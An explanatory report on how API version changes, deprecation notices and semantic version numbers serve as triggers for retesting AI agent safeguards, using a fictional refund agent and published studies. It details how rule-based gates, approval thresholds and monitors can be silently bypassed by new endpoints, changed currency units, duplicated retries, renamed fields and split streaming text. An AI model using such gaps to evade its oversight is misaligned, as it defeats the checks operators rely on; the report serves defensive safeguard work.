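# API version numbers, deprecation headers and changelogs as triggers for retesting AI agent safeguards

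## What an agent safeguard assumes about an API

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one program offers to others. Through a shop's API, for example, an outside program can look up orders, change addresses or issue refunds. AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools and APIs, not only by writing text. Companies that deploy agents put safeguards around these calls, such as rules, filters, approval steps and monitors that stop, limit or report harmful actions. A team tests a safeguard against the API as it exists that day, but the provider, the company that runs the API, keeps changing it afterwards.

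Providers announce many of these changes through numbered or dated versions, changelogs, and deprecation notices, which mark operations that still work but that developers should stop relying on. A safeguard team could treat each announcement as a reason to revalidate the safeguard, that is, to repeat its tests and check whether the earlier result still holds. How well this works depends on how many changes providers announce and whether they announce the ones that matter for safety.

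An external API may change its response format without warning, whereas Intel's processors have stayed compatible with old programs for over 45 years (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026, *Model-Native Computing Architecture*). When an API is updated, agents' notes on which calls worked last time become invalid. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls version tracking for these notes "essential but rarely implemented". A safeguard's test result is much like one of these notes, so an API update can invalidate it too.

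### How an agent calls an API

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that defines its arguments. The model responds with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The developer's code, not the model, runs the operation, often by calling an API. The code then passes the result back to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes. The model's only information about the operation comes from the schema and the results.

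The API call is usually an HTTP request, the kind of message that web browsers send. Its method is a verb such as GET (read something), POST (send data that may change something) or DELETE, and its endpoint is the address of the operation, such as /refunds. Parameters carry details like an order number, and headers carry side information like the caller's credentials. MDN's *A typical HTTP session* describes the response as a status code for success or failure, followed by headers and then the data. Version labels are often sent in headers. For example, a sample request in Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* includes the line "anthropic-version: 2023-06-01", where the date is the API version the caller wants.

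An HTTP method does not fully determine what an API call does. GET should only read data. For POST, the HTTP standard published by the RFC Editor leaves the effect to "the resource's own specific semantics", so the provider alone decides what the call does. The standard also notes that relatively few resources allow DELETE.

### Where a safeguard sits

Some safeguards check a call before it runs. *ActGov* (2026) describes one that sits between the model and the tools and allows a proposed call only if it falls within the task's permissions and breaks no security rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested such a gate on simulated airline customer service, where the share of state-changing calls that violated the written policy fell from 66.3% for an unguarded agent to 2.6% with the gate. In a retail setting, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The benchmark's tools stayed the same throughout, whereas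 an outside provider's API will change.

Others hand the decision to a person. *Agentao* (2026) sorts each proposed call into allow, ask or deny. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run stops before the tool executes, waits for someone to approve or reject the call, and resumes from the saved state. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) recommends pausing for approval before database writes and calls to external APIs. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests deciding which tools need approval by rating each one on whether it can write data, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake. It gives large refunds as an example of an action that needs human oversight.

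A monitor reads the logs after the call, so it cannot prevent the first bad refund. It can, however, detect a pattern that no single call would show.

### A constructed example

In this fictional example, a shop's customer-service agent answers messages and issues refunds through the shop's API. For a typical refund, the agent's tool sends POST /refunds with an order number and an amount of 180, and the API returns a success code, the customer's number and the amount paid.

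The safeguard blocks every DELETE call and sends any POST /refunds call above $200 to a human. A monitor reads the logged responses, adds up the "amount" field for each customer, and raises an alert when one customer has received more than $500 in a day. In March the team ran 60 scripted attempts to get money out of the agent improperly, some with instructions hidden in customer messages. The safeguard stopped or reported all 60.

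Real deployments use rules like these. Lin and colleagues mention approval policies that require a human to confirm any DELETE operation, and OpenRouter's *Human-in-the-Loop Tools for the Agent SDK* includes sample code that approves payments under 100 automatically and holds the rest for a person to approve.

### Five assumptions in the refund rule

The rule matches endpoint names. If the shop moves refunds to POST /payments/refunds, a $900 refund on the new path matches neither pattern and goes through. The DELETE half of the rule can fail too, since a provider can also remove an order through a POST call. Shopify, a platform for online shops, made a comparable change. Its API uses GraphQL, a query language in which operations have names instead of the paths used in the example. According to Shopify's *Returns Processing APIs replaces Return Refund APIs*, an operation called returnProcess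 replaces returnRefund and combines the payment with the decision on what happens to the returned goods. A rule that looked for returnRefund would miss returnProcess.

How soon an agent can use a new API path depends on its tools. If a developer wrote a tool by hand around POST /refunds, the agent can't use the new path until someone edits the tool. An agent with a general-purpose HTTP tool, or with tools generated automatically from the provider's API description, could be using the new path the next day.

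The safeguard also assumes that "amount" is still in dollars, as it was in March. If the shop starts to read it in the currency the customer paid in, a refund of 190 on a British order passes as below the $200 limit, although at $1.30 to the pound it is worth $247. A switch from dollars to cents would send every refund above $2 to the human queue. That would protect the money, but reviewers who face hundreds of trivial requests may stop reading them. ReturnZap's *GraphQL API Documentation*, for a returns app that works with Shopify, gives each sum in both the shop's currency and the customer's, so a developer has to pick one. OpenRouter's sample rule compares a number with 100 and doesn't specify a currency.

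The rule also depends on POST /refunds being the only way for money to leave the shop. Suppose the shop adds an optional "refund" field to the endpoint that cancels orders. Every old call behaves as before, but a customer who talks the agent into cancelling a $900 order can now get $900 back with no human involved. The March tests could not have tried this, because the field did not exist then. Shopify's *Order cancellation now supports refunds to store credit* (2025) describes this kind of change, which lets a cancelled order be refunded to store credit as well as to the original payment methods. Shopify's refund call now also accepts store credit, in a parameter separate from the ordinary transactions, so a check that adds up only the transactions gets too low a total. Attaching checks to individual tools does not solve this, since OpenAI's tool guardrails run only on the tools they are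 attached to.

Error behaviour is easier to overlook. The team assumed that an error meant no money had moved. Suppose the shop starts to process refunds in a queue, and its server sometimes reports a timeout after a refund has entered the queue. The agent tries again, and the customer receives $150 twice, in two calls that are each below $200. The total of $300 does not trigger the monitor either. Under the HTTP standard, clients should not automatically repeat a POST unless repeating it is known to be harmless, but a model can bypass a retry setting in the client's code by making the call again after it receives an error message.

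Shopify's own change made its API safer. From version 2026-04, Shopify requires protection against duplicates for certain operations, including refunds (*2026-04*, 2026). The caller attaches an idempotency key, which lets the server recognise a repeated request, and Shopify guarantees that it will process each operation only once. An old test of error handling would still need repeating after this change, because a tool that generates a new key for every attempt gets none of the protection.

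Last, the monitor depends on the fields it reads. If the shop renames "amount" to "refund_total", a monitor that counts a missing field as zero will add up zeros and raise no alert, so the failure will look the same as a day without fraud. Shopify's *Developer changelog* (2024) advises developers to avoid receiptJson, a field on payment transactions, because its structure is inconsistent. Event messages can change too. Shopify stopped sending its cart-update message when an update leaves the cart unchanged, so any monitor that counted those messages would now get different totals.

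A mechanical check can find some of these breaks. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from written policies, then compared the rules with the tools' schemas. The comparison repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules, in some cases because a rule used an argument that the tool did not take. Running a similar check after an API change would flag a renamed parameter but miss the change of currency, because the field is still there and holds a number.

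### Three questions to ask after a change

An API change raises three questions: whether the client program (the code that makes the calls) still runs, whether the call still does the same thing, and whether the safeguard still catches what it should.

The answers can differ. If the shop removes POST /refunds, the client program fails and customers complain, but no money is paid out improperly. With the new cancellation field, the program runs and every old call keeps its meaning, but the safeguard now has a gap. A program can also run but have the wrong effect. Shopify warns in its documentation that developers who use the older refundCreate call for returns risk refunding the wrong item when an order contains several of the same product.

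*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily tests miss changes of this second sort. It studied programming-language runtimes and a database, not web APIs, but the problem carries over. Some updates raise an error, but with others every call succeeds and the result differs, as when Python's sum() returns a more accurate total that no longer matches a stored ledger. The study used 60 documented changes to test how many wrong repairs of the affected programs a release check would let through. With only typical inputs, the check passed 41% of them. Adding one input written from the release note cut that to 6.5%. This gives safeguard teams a reason to do more than rerun the March tests. They can also use the text of an announcement to work out which new case to add.

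Studies of agents under API change often cover only some kinds of change. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests whether a model can still make the right call when parameters are renamed, outdated examples are added to tool descriptions, and similar tools appear alongside the right one. Because what the tool does stays fixed, the tests cannot show what happens when the same call starts to do something else.

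API providers design their change signals for developers whose programs might stop working. Shopify, for example, says to avoid receiptJson in order to prevent app failures. Its reference page for *returnRefund* marks the operation as deprecated and names returnProcess as the replacement. That is enough for a developer to keep a program running, but a safeguard team also needs to know that returnProcess pays out money, which the notice omits.

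### The signals

An OpenAPI description is a machine-readable file that lists an API's operations, parameters and responses. A tool server is a program that provides tools to an agent, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Signal | Who sends it | Where it appears | Can a program read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated version, such as 2026-04 | API provider | Request header, web address or account settings | Yes |
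| Version number, such as 3.2.0 | API provider, or the maintainer of a client library | Package listing or API description file | Yes |
| Deprecation and Sunset headers (the second gives the date on which an endpoint should stop responding) | Provider's server | Response to a call | Yes |
| "Deprecated" flag in OpenAPI | API provider | OpenAPI description | Yes |
| Tool-server notice | Tool server | Message to the program that runs the agent | Yes, but it reports only that the list of tools changed |
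| Changelog | Provider's staff | Web page, feed or email | Dates and tags, yes; the text needs a person or a language model |

The signals that are easiest for a program to read tend to hold the least detail. A new version label shows that something changed, but not what. A program can follow the feed of Shopify's *Developer changelog* and filter its tags, but it would have to read the prose to detect that cancelling an order can now pay out store credit.

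## Dated API versions and what a pinned version keeps fixed

A dated version is an API version named after its release date, such as 2026-04. The client program specifies a date, and the provider's server behaves as the provider promised for that version, even after newer ones come out. Developers pin a version by setting the date in their code or account settings, so it changes only when someone decides to change it. If the shop in the refund example offered dated versions, its safeguard team could pin the one it tested in March and expect at least part of the API to stay the same.

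### From the request to the response

Suppose the shop's March version is 2026-03-01. The agent's tool sends POST /refunds with that date in a header, and the server's response contains the "amount" field. In September the shop renames the field to "refund_total". This is a breaking change, meaning it can make existing client programs fail, so the shop publishes it under a new date, 2026-09-01. The agent's requests still carry the March date and the server answers them with "amount", so the monitor that adds up refunds keeps working. Some weeks later the team runs its safeguard tests against 2026-09-01, corrects the monitor and changes the date in the header.

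Stripe, an online payments company, has long handled API versions in roughly this way. According to its archived guide *API upgrades*, an account's first request sets its version, which stays the same until the customer chooses to upgrade.

A new date does not always mean a breaking change. The current version in Stripe's *Versioning* is 2026-11-18.endive, a date followed by the name of a major release. Stripe publishes a new dated version every month without breaking changes, and twice a year it starts a new major release whose first version contains them. A team that retested at every new date would do so about twelve times a year, compared with twice if it retested only when the name changed.

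### Four providers compared

Anthropic's *API versions*, GitHub's *API Versions* and the versioning guides of Stripe and Shopify each describe a different way to version an API. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, and GitHub hosts software projects.

| | Anthropic | Stripe | GitHub | Shopify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the client sets the version | anthropic-version header | Stripe-Version header, client library or account settings | X-GitHub-Api-Version header | Web address of the request |
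| If the client names no version | The header is compulsory | The account's default version applies | 2022-11-28 applies, for now | The oldest supported version applies |
| How long a version lives | No published end date for 2023-06-01 | No expiry date in the versioning guides | At least 24 months after the next version comes out | At least 12 months |
| What happens after expiry | Not stated | Not stated | The server returns an error, 410 Gone | The oldest version still accessible answers instead |

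Leaving the version out of a request is risky because the default can change. GitHub will support version 2022-11-28 until March 10, 2028. After that, calls that name no version will default to the next oldest, 2026-03-10. According to GitHub's *REST API version 2026-03-10 is now available* (2026), that is its first dated version to include breaking changes. A developer whose code names no version would receive those changes even if nobody on the team had changed anything.

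Stripe keeps an account's default API version in the account settings. Someone with dashboard access can upgrade it, which immediately changes the version used for every call without a version header. Stripe's *Upgrade your integration* recommends setting the version in code so that it doesn't depend on the dashboard setting. Stripe requires the header for calls made with an organization API key.

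Digital Matters' *New Claude API SDK Major Versions* (2026) found no end date for Anthropic's old version, 2023-06-01, as of October 22, 2026. An earlier edition of Anthropic's guide stated that previous versions "are considered deprecated and may be unavailable for new users", but the current edition has dropped the sentence. The lack of a deadline is convenient for developers, but a safeguard team that waits for one before retesting could wait for years. Other providers retire versions quickly, sometimes two at once. monday.com's *Deprecating versions 2025-01 and 2024-10 on February 15th, 2026* (2025) gave six months' notice that two dated versions would end on the same day.

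### What happens when a version expires

An agent that requests an expired version of GitHub's API gets a 410 error. Shopify instead answers the request with the oldest stable version still accessible, which it calls falling forward. The call succeeds, but the API may behave differently from the version the developer chose.

Shopify releases a new API version and expires an old one every quarter, so a client that never updates its pin eventually changes versions four times a year. Version 2025-10 expired on October 16, 2026, and a client that still requests it has been getting 2026-01 since then. When 2026-01 expires on January 16, 2027, the same client will start to get 2026-04.

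Some of these moves will be noticeable. Version 2026-04 requires an idempotency key for refunds, so a tool that sends refunds without keys should start to fail in January. A renamed response field would not make refunds fail, so the agent would keep paying them while the monitor added up a field that no longer existed.

A silent substitution is therefore worse for a safeguard than an error. When the server returns 410, the refund fails, errors accumulate in the log, and an engineer investigates, probably the same day. The safeguard may be out of date, but no call gets past it. After a silent substitution, calls succeed against a version that nobody tested the safeguard on, and engineers see no errors that would lead them to investigate.

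A monitor can also miss an error if it fetches its own data from the API and treats a failed request as an empty list. A 410 response will then leave it with no data to check, while the agent's calls might keep working, for example because the agent's tool doesn't specify an API version.

An agent's tool can detect Shopify's substitutions by comparing the version it requested with the X-Shopify-API-Version header in each response, which gives the version the server used. A mismatch means that the pin has expired. Webhooks, the messages that a provider sends to a client when something happens, carry the same header and also fall forward. In Shopify (2021), the company said that it would switch over expired calls shortly after October 1, at its own discretion. It now publishes the day and hour for each version, which makes the switch easier to plan for.

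### Changes that reach a pinned client anyway

A pin holds back only what the provider counts as breaking. GitHub publishes lists of both kinds of change. Its breaking changes include:

- removing an operation
- removing or renaming a parameter or a response field
- adding a required parameter, or making an optional one required
- changing the type of a parameter or response field
- removing enum values (an enum is a field with a fixed set of permitted values)
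- adding a validation rule to an existing parameter
- changing authentication or authorization requirements

GitHub makes additive changes available in all supported API versions, so a client pinned to 2022-11-28 gets them too. These changes include new operations, optional parameters, optional request headers, response fields, response headers and enum values.

Anthropic promises to preserve the existing input and output parameters of a version, but it may add optional inputs, add values to the output, add variants to enum-like output values (such as new types of streaming event) and change the conditions for specific error types. GitHub's list of additive changes doesn't include changes to error conditions, which matter for agents because their retry behaviour depends on which errors they receive.

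Stripe also treats new API resources and new optional request parameters as compatible, according to bensu's *Breaking changes in JSON APIs*, a guide that draws on experience with Stripe's API. But Stripe has been stricter than GitHub and Anthropic about new enum values in at least one case. Stripe's *API バージョン*, a Japanese edition of an older version list, includes five new values for the reason behind a decision on a card payment, such as "cardholder_blocked" and "pin_blocked", among the changes in version 2024-06-20 that require action. This caution was justified because a monitor that raises an alert for a fixed set of reasons will ignore a new one.

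Shopify makes the strongest promise, that a stable version is "guaranteed not to change for its supported lifetime". But the promise covers only the APIs that Shopify lists as versioned. The Catalog API and the OAuth endpoints are not versioned and may change at any time. Shop owners grant apps limited permissions through the OAuth endpoints, so a team that relies on an agent's credentials lacking permission to issue refunds is relying partly on an unversioned part of the API.

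In rare cases, GitHub may make a breaking change to an existing version to deal with a critical security flaw, a data exposure or a severe reliability problem, without advance notice if it has to act immediately. It may also bypass the normal process to withdraw functions from services with very low usage, after contacting the affected developers.

Here is how the changes from the refund example would fare if the shop used GitHub's lists.

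| Change at the shop | GitHub's class | Does a pin hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| New endpoint POST /payments/refunds | Additive | No |
| Removal of the old POST /refunds | Breaking | Yes |
| "amount" now read in the customer's currency | On neither list | No explicit promise |
| Optional "refund" field on cancellations | Additive | No |
| Timeouts after a refund has entered the queue | On neither list | No explicit promise |
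| "amount" in the response renamed to "refund_total" | Breaking | Yes |

The pin is certain to hold back only two of the six changes. It protects the monitor from the renamed field, which is an important protection. It does not hold back the new cancellation field, because adding that field would not break any old client program. The currency change is harder to classify. GitHub defines a breaking change as one that could break an integration, and a provider could reasonably include a change of meaning in that definition. But the lists of breaking changes cover names, types and requirements, and the currency change alters none of these.

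### What Anthropic changed in version 2026-10-21

Anthropic released version 2026-10-21 more than three years after the previous one, 2023-06-01. Some changes in the new version cause an immediate error, while others can go unnoticed.

The errors come from the Messages API, through which programs send text to Claude and receive its replies. Three kinds of request now return status 400, the HTTP code for a bad request:

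- requests that send temperature, top_p or top_k, which adjust how random the model's output is
- requests that place a document block directly in an assistant message, which is a message in the model's role
- requests with a non-empty list of citations on a text block in a user message

The sampling settings trigger the error even at their default values (EconoTimes, *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields*, 2026). An agent that sends one of them gets no reply from the model and cannot take its next step, so people will soon notice the failure.

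Fixing the error can still change how the agent behaves. The obvious fix is to delete the temperature setting, and the API then uses its default of 1.0. This changes nothing for Claude 4.7 and later models, which already ran only at default settings. But a team using Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have set a low temperature to make the agent more predictable, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's migration guide offers no substitute. In that case, the 60 scripted attacks from March tested a more predictable agent than the one now running. The team should repeat each attack several times, because a less predictable agent may resist it on one run but not on the next.

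Some changes are harder to notice because requests still succeed. In the Admin API, which manages an organization's members, keys and limits, and the Claude Enterprise Analytics API, which reports usage and cost, seven pieces of information have moved to new field names. The last column gives hypothetical examples of checks that could stop working.

| Old field | New field | Check at risk |
|---|---|---|
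| roles (of an access group) | role_ids | Alert when a group gains a powerful role |
| group_id (of a group member) | rbac_group_id | Count of the members in each group |
| name (of a role) | display_name | Search for roles with "admin" in the name |
| group_type (of a rate limit) | group.type | Alert when a particular limit rises |
| workspace_id (of an API key) | scope.workspace_id | Check that an agent's key is confined to one workspace |
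| actor.email (in usage and cost reports) | actor.email_address | Spending alert for each user |
| summaries (in activity reports) | data | Alert on unusual activity |

Whether a check reports a missing field depends on how its author wrote it. In Python, record["summaries"] stops the program if the field is missing, while the equally common record.get("summaries", []) returns an empty list and lets the program continue without an error.

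Under the new version, an API key that works in all workspaces has no scope.workspace_id. A team that updates the field name but still skips keys with no recorded workspace will fail to check the keys with the widest access.

Version 2023-06-01 introduced a similar hazard. In earlier versions, each streaming event repeated the whole reply so far, as in "Hello", "Hello my", "Hello my name". Since the change, each event has contained only the next piece. A filter that checked events one at a time for a forbidden phrase would have found it in the old format but could miss it in the new one, because the phrase may be split across several events.

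### When a library upgrade moves the pin

Many developers never write the version header themselves because their SDK (software development kit), a library that builds the requests, fills in the date. On October 21, 2026, Anthropic released SDK versions that send 2026-10-21 by default, including Python 2.0.0, TypeScript 1.0.0, Go 2.0.0 and Java 3.0.0 (Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* lists them all). Older SDK versions still send 2023-06-01.

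The SDK version then determines the API date, which makes the pin easy to miss. If a project's configuration allows "anthropic 1.0 or later", the next fresh installation may fetch Python SDK 2.0.0, and the agent's requests will carry a new API date even though the project's own code hasn't changed. Bots that merge library updates automatically can have the same effect. Digital Matters warns about both routes and advises developers to pin the current major version of the SDK and upgrade deliberately.

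Stripe's libraries behave similarly. From version 6 of the Python library, requests use the API version that was current when that release came out, whereas version 5 and earlier used the account's default. In Java, Go and .NET, the library fixes the API version, and developers change it by installing a different release. In Ruby, Python, PHP and Node, they can override it for all calls or for a single one.

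A new major SDK version does not always bring a new API version. Anthropic released Python SDK 1.0 in August 2026, when 2023-06-01 was still its latest API version, and Stripe sometimes publishes a major SDK version alongside a compatible monthly API release. The October SDKs contain breaking changes of their own, such as sending credentials in a different header. A gateway that identifies agents by the old header would need an update even if the API date stayed the same.

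Smaller SDK releases can matter too. In August 2026, several of Anthropic's SDKs stopped sending two beta headers, which are dated labels that request the behaviour of a feature still in testing. One consequence is that the method client.beta.skills.delete() now deletes a Skill, a reusable package of instructions for an agent, along with all its versions. Anthropic's release notes list the Python release as 1.2.0, which is not a major version. The beta date had acted as a second pin, and the SDKs dropped it. This change was safety-relevant for a safeguard that allowed the call because of what it used to delete, but the anthropic-version date did not reflect it.

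The most reliable record of the version in use is the request itself. If a team's gateway logs the version and beta headers of every outgoing call, the team can see that a pin has changed, whichever library or setting changed it.

### How common dated versions are

*How Are Web APIs Versioned in Practice?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024), the largest survey of API versioning, examines 603,293 OpenAPI descriptions from 2015 to 2023 and sorts their version labels by format. The total is larger than the number of APIs because it includes about 166,000 saved states of 5,218 APIs from GitHub.

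The share of version labels that are dates depends heavily on where the files came from. In APIs.guru, a curated collection of about 4,000 descriptions, 39.77% had a label in year-month-day form, compared with 31.82% of about 45,000 files from BigQuery, a database that holds a snapshot of GitHub. In the other two sources, three-part numbers such as 1.0.0 were the most common format, at 69.78% on the sharing platform SwaggerHub and 61.68% in the GitHub histories. The researchers could track trends only in these two sources, where dates rose from 0.17% of labels in 2015 to 0.36% in 2023.

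None of these figures shows how many APIs let a client choose a date. A label in a description file may only record when someone last edited the file. The survey's figures on requests are more relevant. Only 0.17% of the APIs had a version header, the method that Anthropic, Stripe and GitHub use, while 26.23% had a version in the web address, most often a plain number such as v1.

A pinned version is also useful only if the provider keeps it running alongside the new one. Serbout and Pautasso found several versions side by side in 3.96% of the APIs.guru descriptions and 14.29% of those on SwaggerHub. They counted version labels in the paths within a single file, so they would have missed providers that put the version in a header or publish a separate file for each version. Even so, if an agent uses ten APIs, probably only a few of them offer dated versions.

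### What a pin gives a safeguard team

The first benefit of pinning is that a team has time to run its safeguard tests against the new version while the agent stays on the old one. Shopify's version 2026-04 came out nine and a half months before 2026-01 expires, and GitHub allows at least two years. Stripe lets developers set the new version date on individual requests in a sandbox, a test environment where no real money moves. Shopify publishes each version as a release candidate three months before it becomes stable, though the candidate may still change.

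Testing before an upgrade is better than relying on a rollback. Stripe gives customers 72 hours to roll back an upgrade of the account's API version (*Payouts are now a capability*, 2025). That is too short to test, for example, a monitor that looks for patterns over a week of refunds.

The second benefit of pinning is that a version change clearly signals when to retest. If the date is in the code, changing it takes an edit that a colleague can review, and the team can require the safeguard to pass its tests again before anyone approves the edit. This works only if the team has found every pin, and there may be more than one. Stripe's webhooks, for example, have their own version, which the developer sets when creating the endpoint that receives them. If the developer doesn't set one, the webhooks follow the account's default. Upgrading the account can then change the fields that the monitor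 reads, even while the agent's calls stay on the old version. A newer, slimmed-down type of Stripe event has no version.

An agent that writes its own HTTP requests may end up using a different version from the pinned one if it leaves out the version header or copies a newer date from the provider's documentation. A gateway between the agent and the API can prevent this by setting the header on every call.

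A safeguard still needs retesting while the pinned version's date stays the same. GitHub released no new dated version between November 2022 and March 2026. A team that retested its safeguard only when the date changed would have run no tests for more than three years, even though its agent could immediately use any operation or optional parameter GitHub added.

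## Semantic version numbers and how often they mark breaking changes

A dated version shows when a version came out, but not how much it changed. Semantic versioning tries to put that information into the number. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a set of rules first written by GitHub co-founder Tom Preston-Werner, gives each version a number of the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH, such as 3.2.0. With each release, developers raise:

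- the major number if they have made an incompatible change
- the minor number if they have added something compatible or marked something as deprecated
- the patch number if they have only fixed bugs in a compatible way

A move from 3.2.0 to 4.0.0 therefore means that old programs may fail, while developers who release 3.3.0 or 3.2.1 promise that old programs will keep working. The promise covers only the public API they have declared. It does not cover versions below 1.0.0, where "Anything MAY change at any time", or pre-release versions such as 4.0.0-beta.

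A safeguard team could use semantic version numbers to reduce testing, by retesting on every major release and skipping the others. This works only if providers follow the versioning rules and the changes that break old programs are also the ones that weaken safeguards.

### How the 2024 study checked the numbers

*How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024) tested the first condition on OpenAPI descriptions from public GitHub repositories. From 270,578 APIs, the researchers kept the 3,075 that had at least ten saved states, used semantic version numbers throughout, and had at least one new version number that came with a change in what the API does. These APIs had 16,053 version changes between 2015 and January 2024.

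For each version change, a program called oasdiff compared the API descriptions before and after. It found 506,273 changes of 195 types. The researchers sorted the types by hand, classing 96 as breaking, such as removing a path, and 66 as non-breaking, such as adding one. They classed the other 33 as undecidable because their effect depends on how strictly the client or server checks messages. For example, an extra response field breaks a client that rejects unknown fields but not one that ignores them.

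About a third of all changes were undecidable, so the researchers calculated each result twice, counting those changes as harmless in the best case and as breaking in the worst case.

### Scoring the major-release trigger

The table shows how many releases of each type contained at least one breaking change. The worst-case figures include every release except those with only non-breaking changes.

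| Release type | Releases | With a breaking change, best case | With a breaking change, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1,296 | 705 (54%) | 813 (63%) |
| Minor | 6,497 | 3,232 (50%) | 4,435 (68%) |
| Patch | 7,542 | 3,878 (51%) | 5,490 (73%) |
| All | 15,335 | 7,815 (51%) | 10,738 (70%) |

A trigger's recall is the share of relevant changes that it announces, and its precision is the share of its alarms that correspond to a relevant change. If a relevant change is a release with at least one breaking change, the best case gives:

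- recall = 705 / (705 + 3,232 + 3,878) = 705 / 7,815 = 9%
- precision = 705 / 1,296 = 54%

A team that retested only on major releases would have skipped 7,110 of the 7,815 releases with breaking changes.

Retesting on major releases is only slightly better than random selection at catching breaking changes. A team using this rule would have retested on 1,296 releases, 705 (54%) of which contained a breaking change. The same number of releases chosen at random would have included about 660 with breaking changes, because 51% of all releases contained one. If every potentially breaking change is counted as breaking, random selection would have done better, since 63% of major releases contained such a change, compared with 70% of all releases.

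Retesting on minor releases as well would raise recall to 50%, but only because the team would then retest on 51% of all releases.

The counts include 1,131 cases in which the version number went down, for instance because a developer withdrew 2.0.0 and returned to 1.9.0. For upgrades alone, the median number of breaking changes was zero for major, minor and patch releases, so oasdiff detected no breaking changes in at least half of the major upgrades. The counts exclude 718 changes that affected only the label, such as from alpha to beta. Including them could only lower the recall, because none would have set off the trigger.

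Removing a path is one of the clearest breaking changes, but it seldom led to a new major version number. Serbout and Pautasso found 1,463 version changes that removed at least one path without deprecating it first. Of these, 246 were major, 629 were minor, 557 were patches and 31 changed only the label. If the shop in the refund example behaved like these APIs and deleted POST /refunds, the chance that it would do so in a major release would be about one in six.

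### Two corrections to the published figures

The study's text says minor upgrades contained 87,471 breaking changes, but the table beside it lists 54,443 and gives 87,471 as the number of undecidable ones. The table must be right, because the study also reports an average of 9.02 breaking changes per minor upgrade, which comes to about 54,460 across 6,038 upgrades. The same mistake appears for major upgrades, where the text gives 7,866 instead of 11,920. By the table's figures, major upgrades contained 8% of all 151,329 breaking changes, close to the recall calculated from releases.

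The study's main result also needs correcting. The researchers report that in the best case, 517 APIs marked every breaking change with a major release and 1,970 did not. The 517 include 339 APIs whose only potentially breaking changes were undecidable, which the best case treats as harmless. The study also counts these 339 among the 927 APIs that never broke compatibility. Removing them leaves 178 APIs that always marked breaking changes with a major release, about 8% of the 2,148 with at least one definite breaking change. In the worst case, 180 of 2,487 APIs did so, or 7%.

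*Web API Design and Evolution* (Serbout, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reprints the study and repeats its error about minor upgrades, so it is not an independent confirmation. It says that 15% of the APIs with breaking changes are compliant in the best case, but the corrected figure is 8%.

### Why the numbers carry so little information

OpenAPI requires every description to have a version field but accepts any text in it. A number like 1.0.0 may therefore come from habit or a template's default rather than from following semantic versioning. In Serbout's data, 1.0.0 accounted for 100,732 of the 257,854 saved states with a three-part number.

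Many developers never change the version number. Serbout and Pautasso's *An empirical study of Web API versioning practices* examined 7,114 APIs with more than ten saved states and found that only 2,390 had ever changed their version label. The 9% recall covers only changes that came with a new number, so it would be lower if it included changes made under an unchanged number.

Other developers raise the major version number very often. One API in that collection went from 1.46.0 to 22.9.1 in five years, while its paths had separate version labels, from v1 to v5. A team that retested at each new major version would have done so about four times a year, much more often than a team that retested at each new path label.

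When the major number is part of the web address, raising it forces every client to switch to new addresses. That probably encourages providers to make breaking changes without a new number. The web-hosting company mittwald publishes weekly notices of breaking changes to an API that stays at "v2". In one week of January 2026, it removed the value "readonly" from the access levels that a caller can request for a user. A team that used this value to give its agent a read-only account would have had to find another way to restrict the agent, but could not have learned this from the version number.

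Serbout and Pautasso suggest two further explanations, that developers misunderstand what counts as breaking or that they want to release new features quickly.

### How far the result can be trusted

Many of the API descriptions in public GitHub repositories may be for APIs that never had users. Someone working on a draft or a student project has no clients to protect and little reason to number releases carefully. Serbout acknowledges that descriptions of APIs that aren't real could have affected the analysis. Requiring ten saved states removes abandoned files, but not drafts that someone keeps editing. Large commercial providers may well number their releases more carefully than the sample as a whole.

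The release percentages also mostly describe the 1,970 non-compliant APIs, which account for 14,423 of the 16,053 version changes. The study states no exception for versions below 1.0.0, so some of the violations it counts are allowed under the rules. It therefore overstates how often developers break the rules, but version numbers are still an unreliable trigger for retesting. A team that doesn't retest when an API moves from 0.4.0 to 0.5.0 will miss any breaking change in that release, even if the rules allow it.

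Studies of software libraries reach similar conclusions but find lower rates. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and concluded that version numbers alone do not reliably show whether an upgrade is safe. *CratesBump* (Hassnain, 2026) checked a random sample of Rust libraries. An automatic checker flagged 31 of 204 minor and patch releases, and Hassnain read the code and confirmed that 24 of the 31 broke the public API.

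| Where | Minor releases with a breaking change | Patch releases with a breaking change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web APIs | 50% | 51% | Serbout and Pautasso |
| Java libraries on Maven, a public repository | 35.7% | 23.8% | A 2017 study reviewed by Chen, Bi and colleagues |
| Rust libraries | At least 14.9% | At least 8.7% | Hassnain |

The Rust sample is small, and its 95% confidence intervals run from 9% to 23% for minor releases and from 5% to 16% for patches. For Java libraries, the share of non-major Maven releases with breaking changes fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018, according to a later study in the same review.

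One likely reason for libraries' better record is that package managers, the programs that install libraries, use these numbers to decide which upgrades are safe. A library developer who mislabels a breaking change may get complaints from users within hours. Web APIs, by contrast, have no package manager between the provider and the client.

The difference matters for agents because they often reach an API through an SDK, which is itself a library. An SDK's version number is more reliable than the one in an API description, but not reliable enough to justify skipping tests. Below 1.0.0, a number other than the first can mark a breaking change. Rust's package manager uses the leftmost nonzero number, so it treats a move from 0.4.5 to 0.5.0 as a major change, which a script that checks only the first number will miss.

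### Breaking changes and safety-relevant changes

The 9% measures how well major releases mark breaking changes, but a safeguard team cares about safety-relevant changes, which alter what an agent's call does or what a safeguard can inspect or block. The study did not label changes this way, but some of its categories closely match the refund example.

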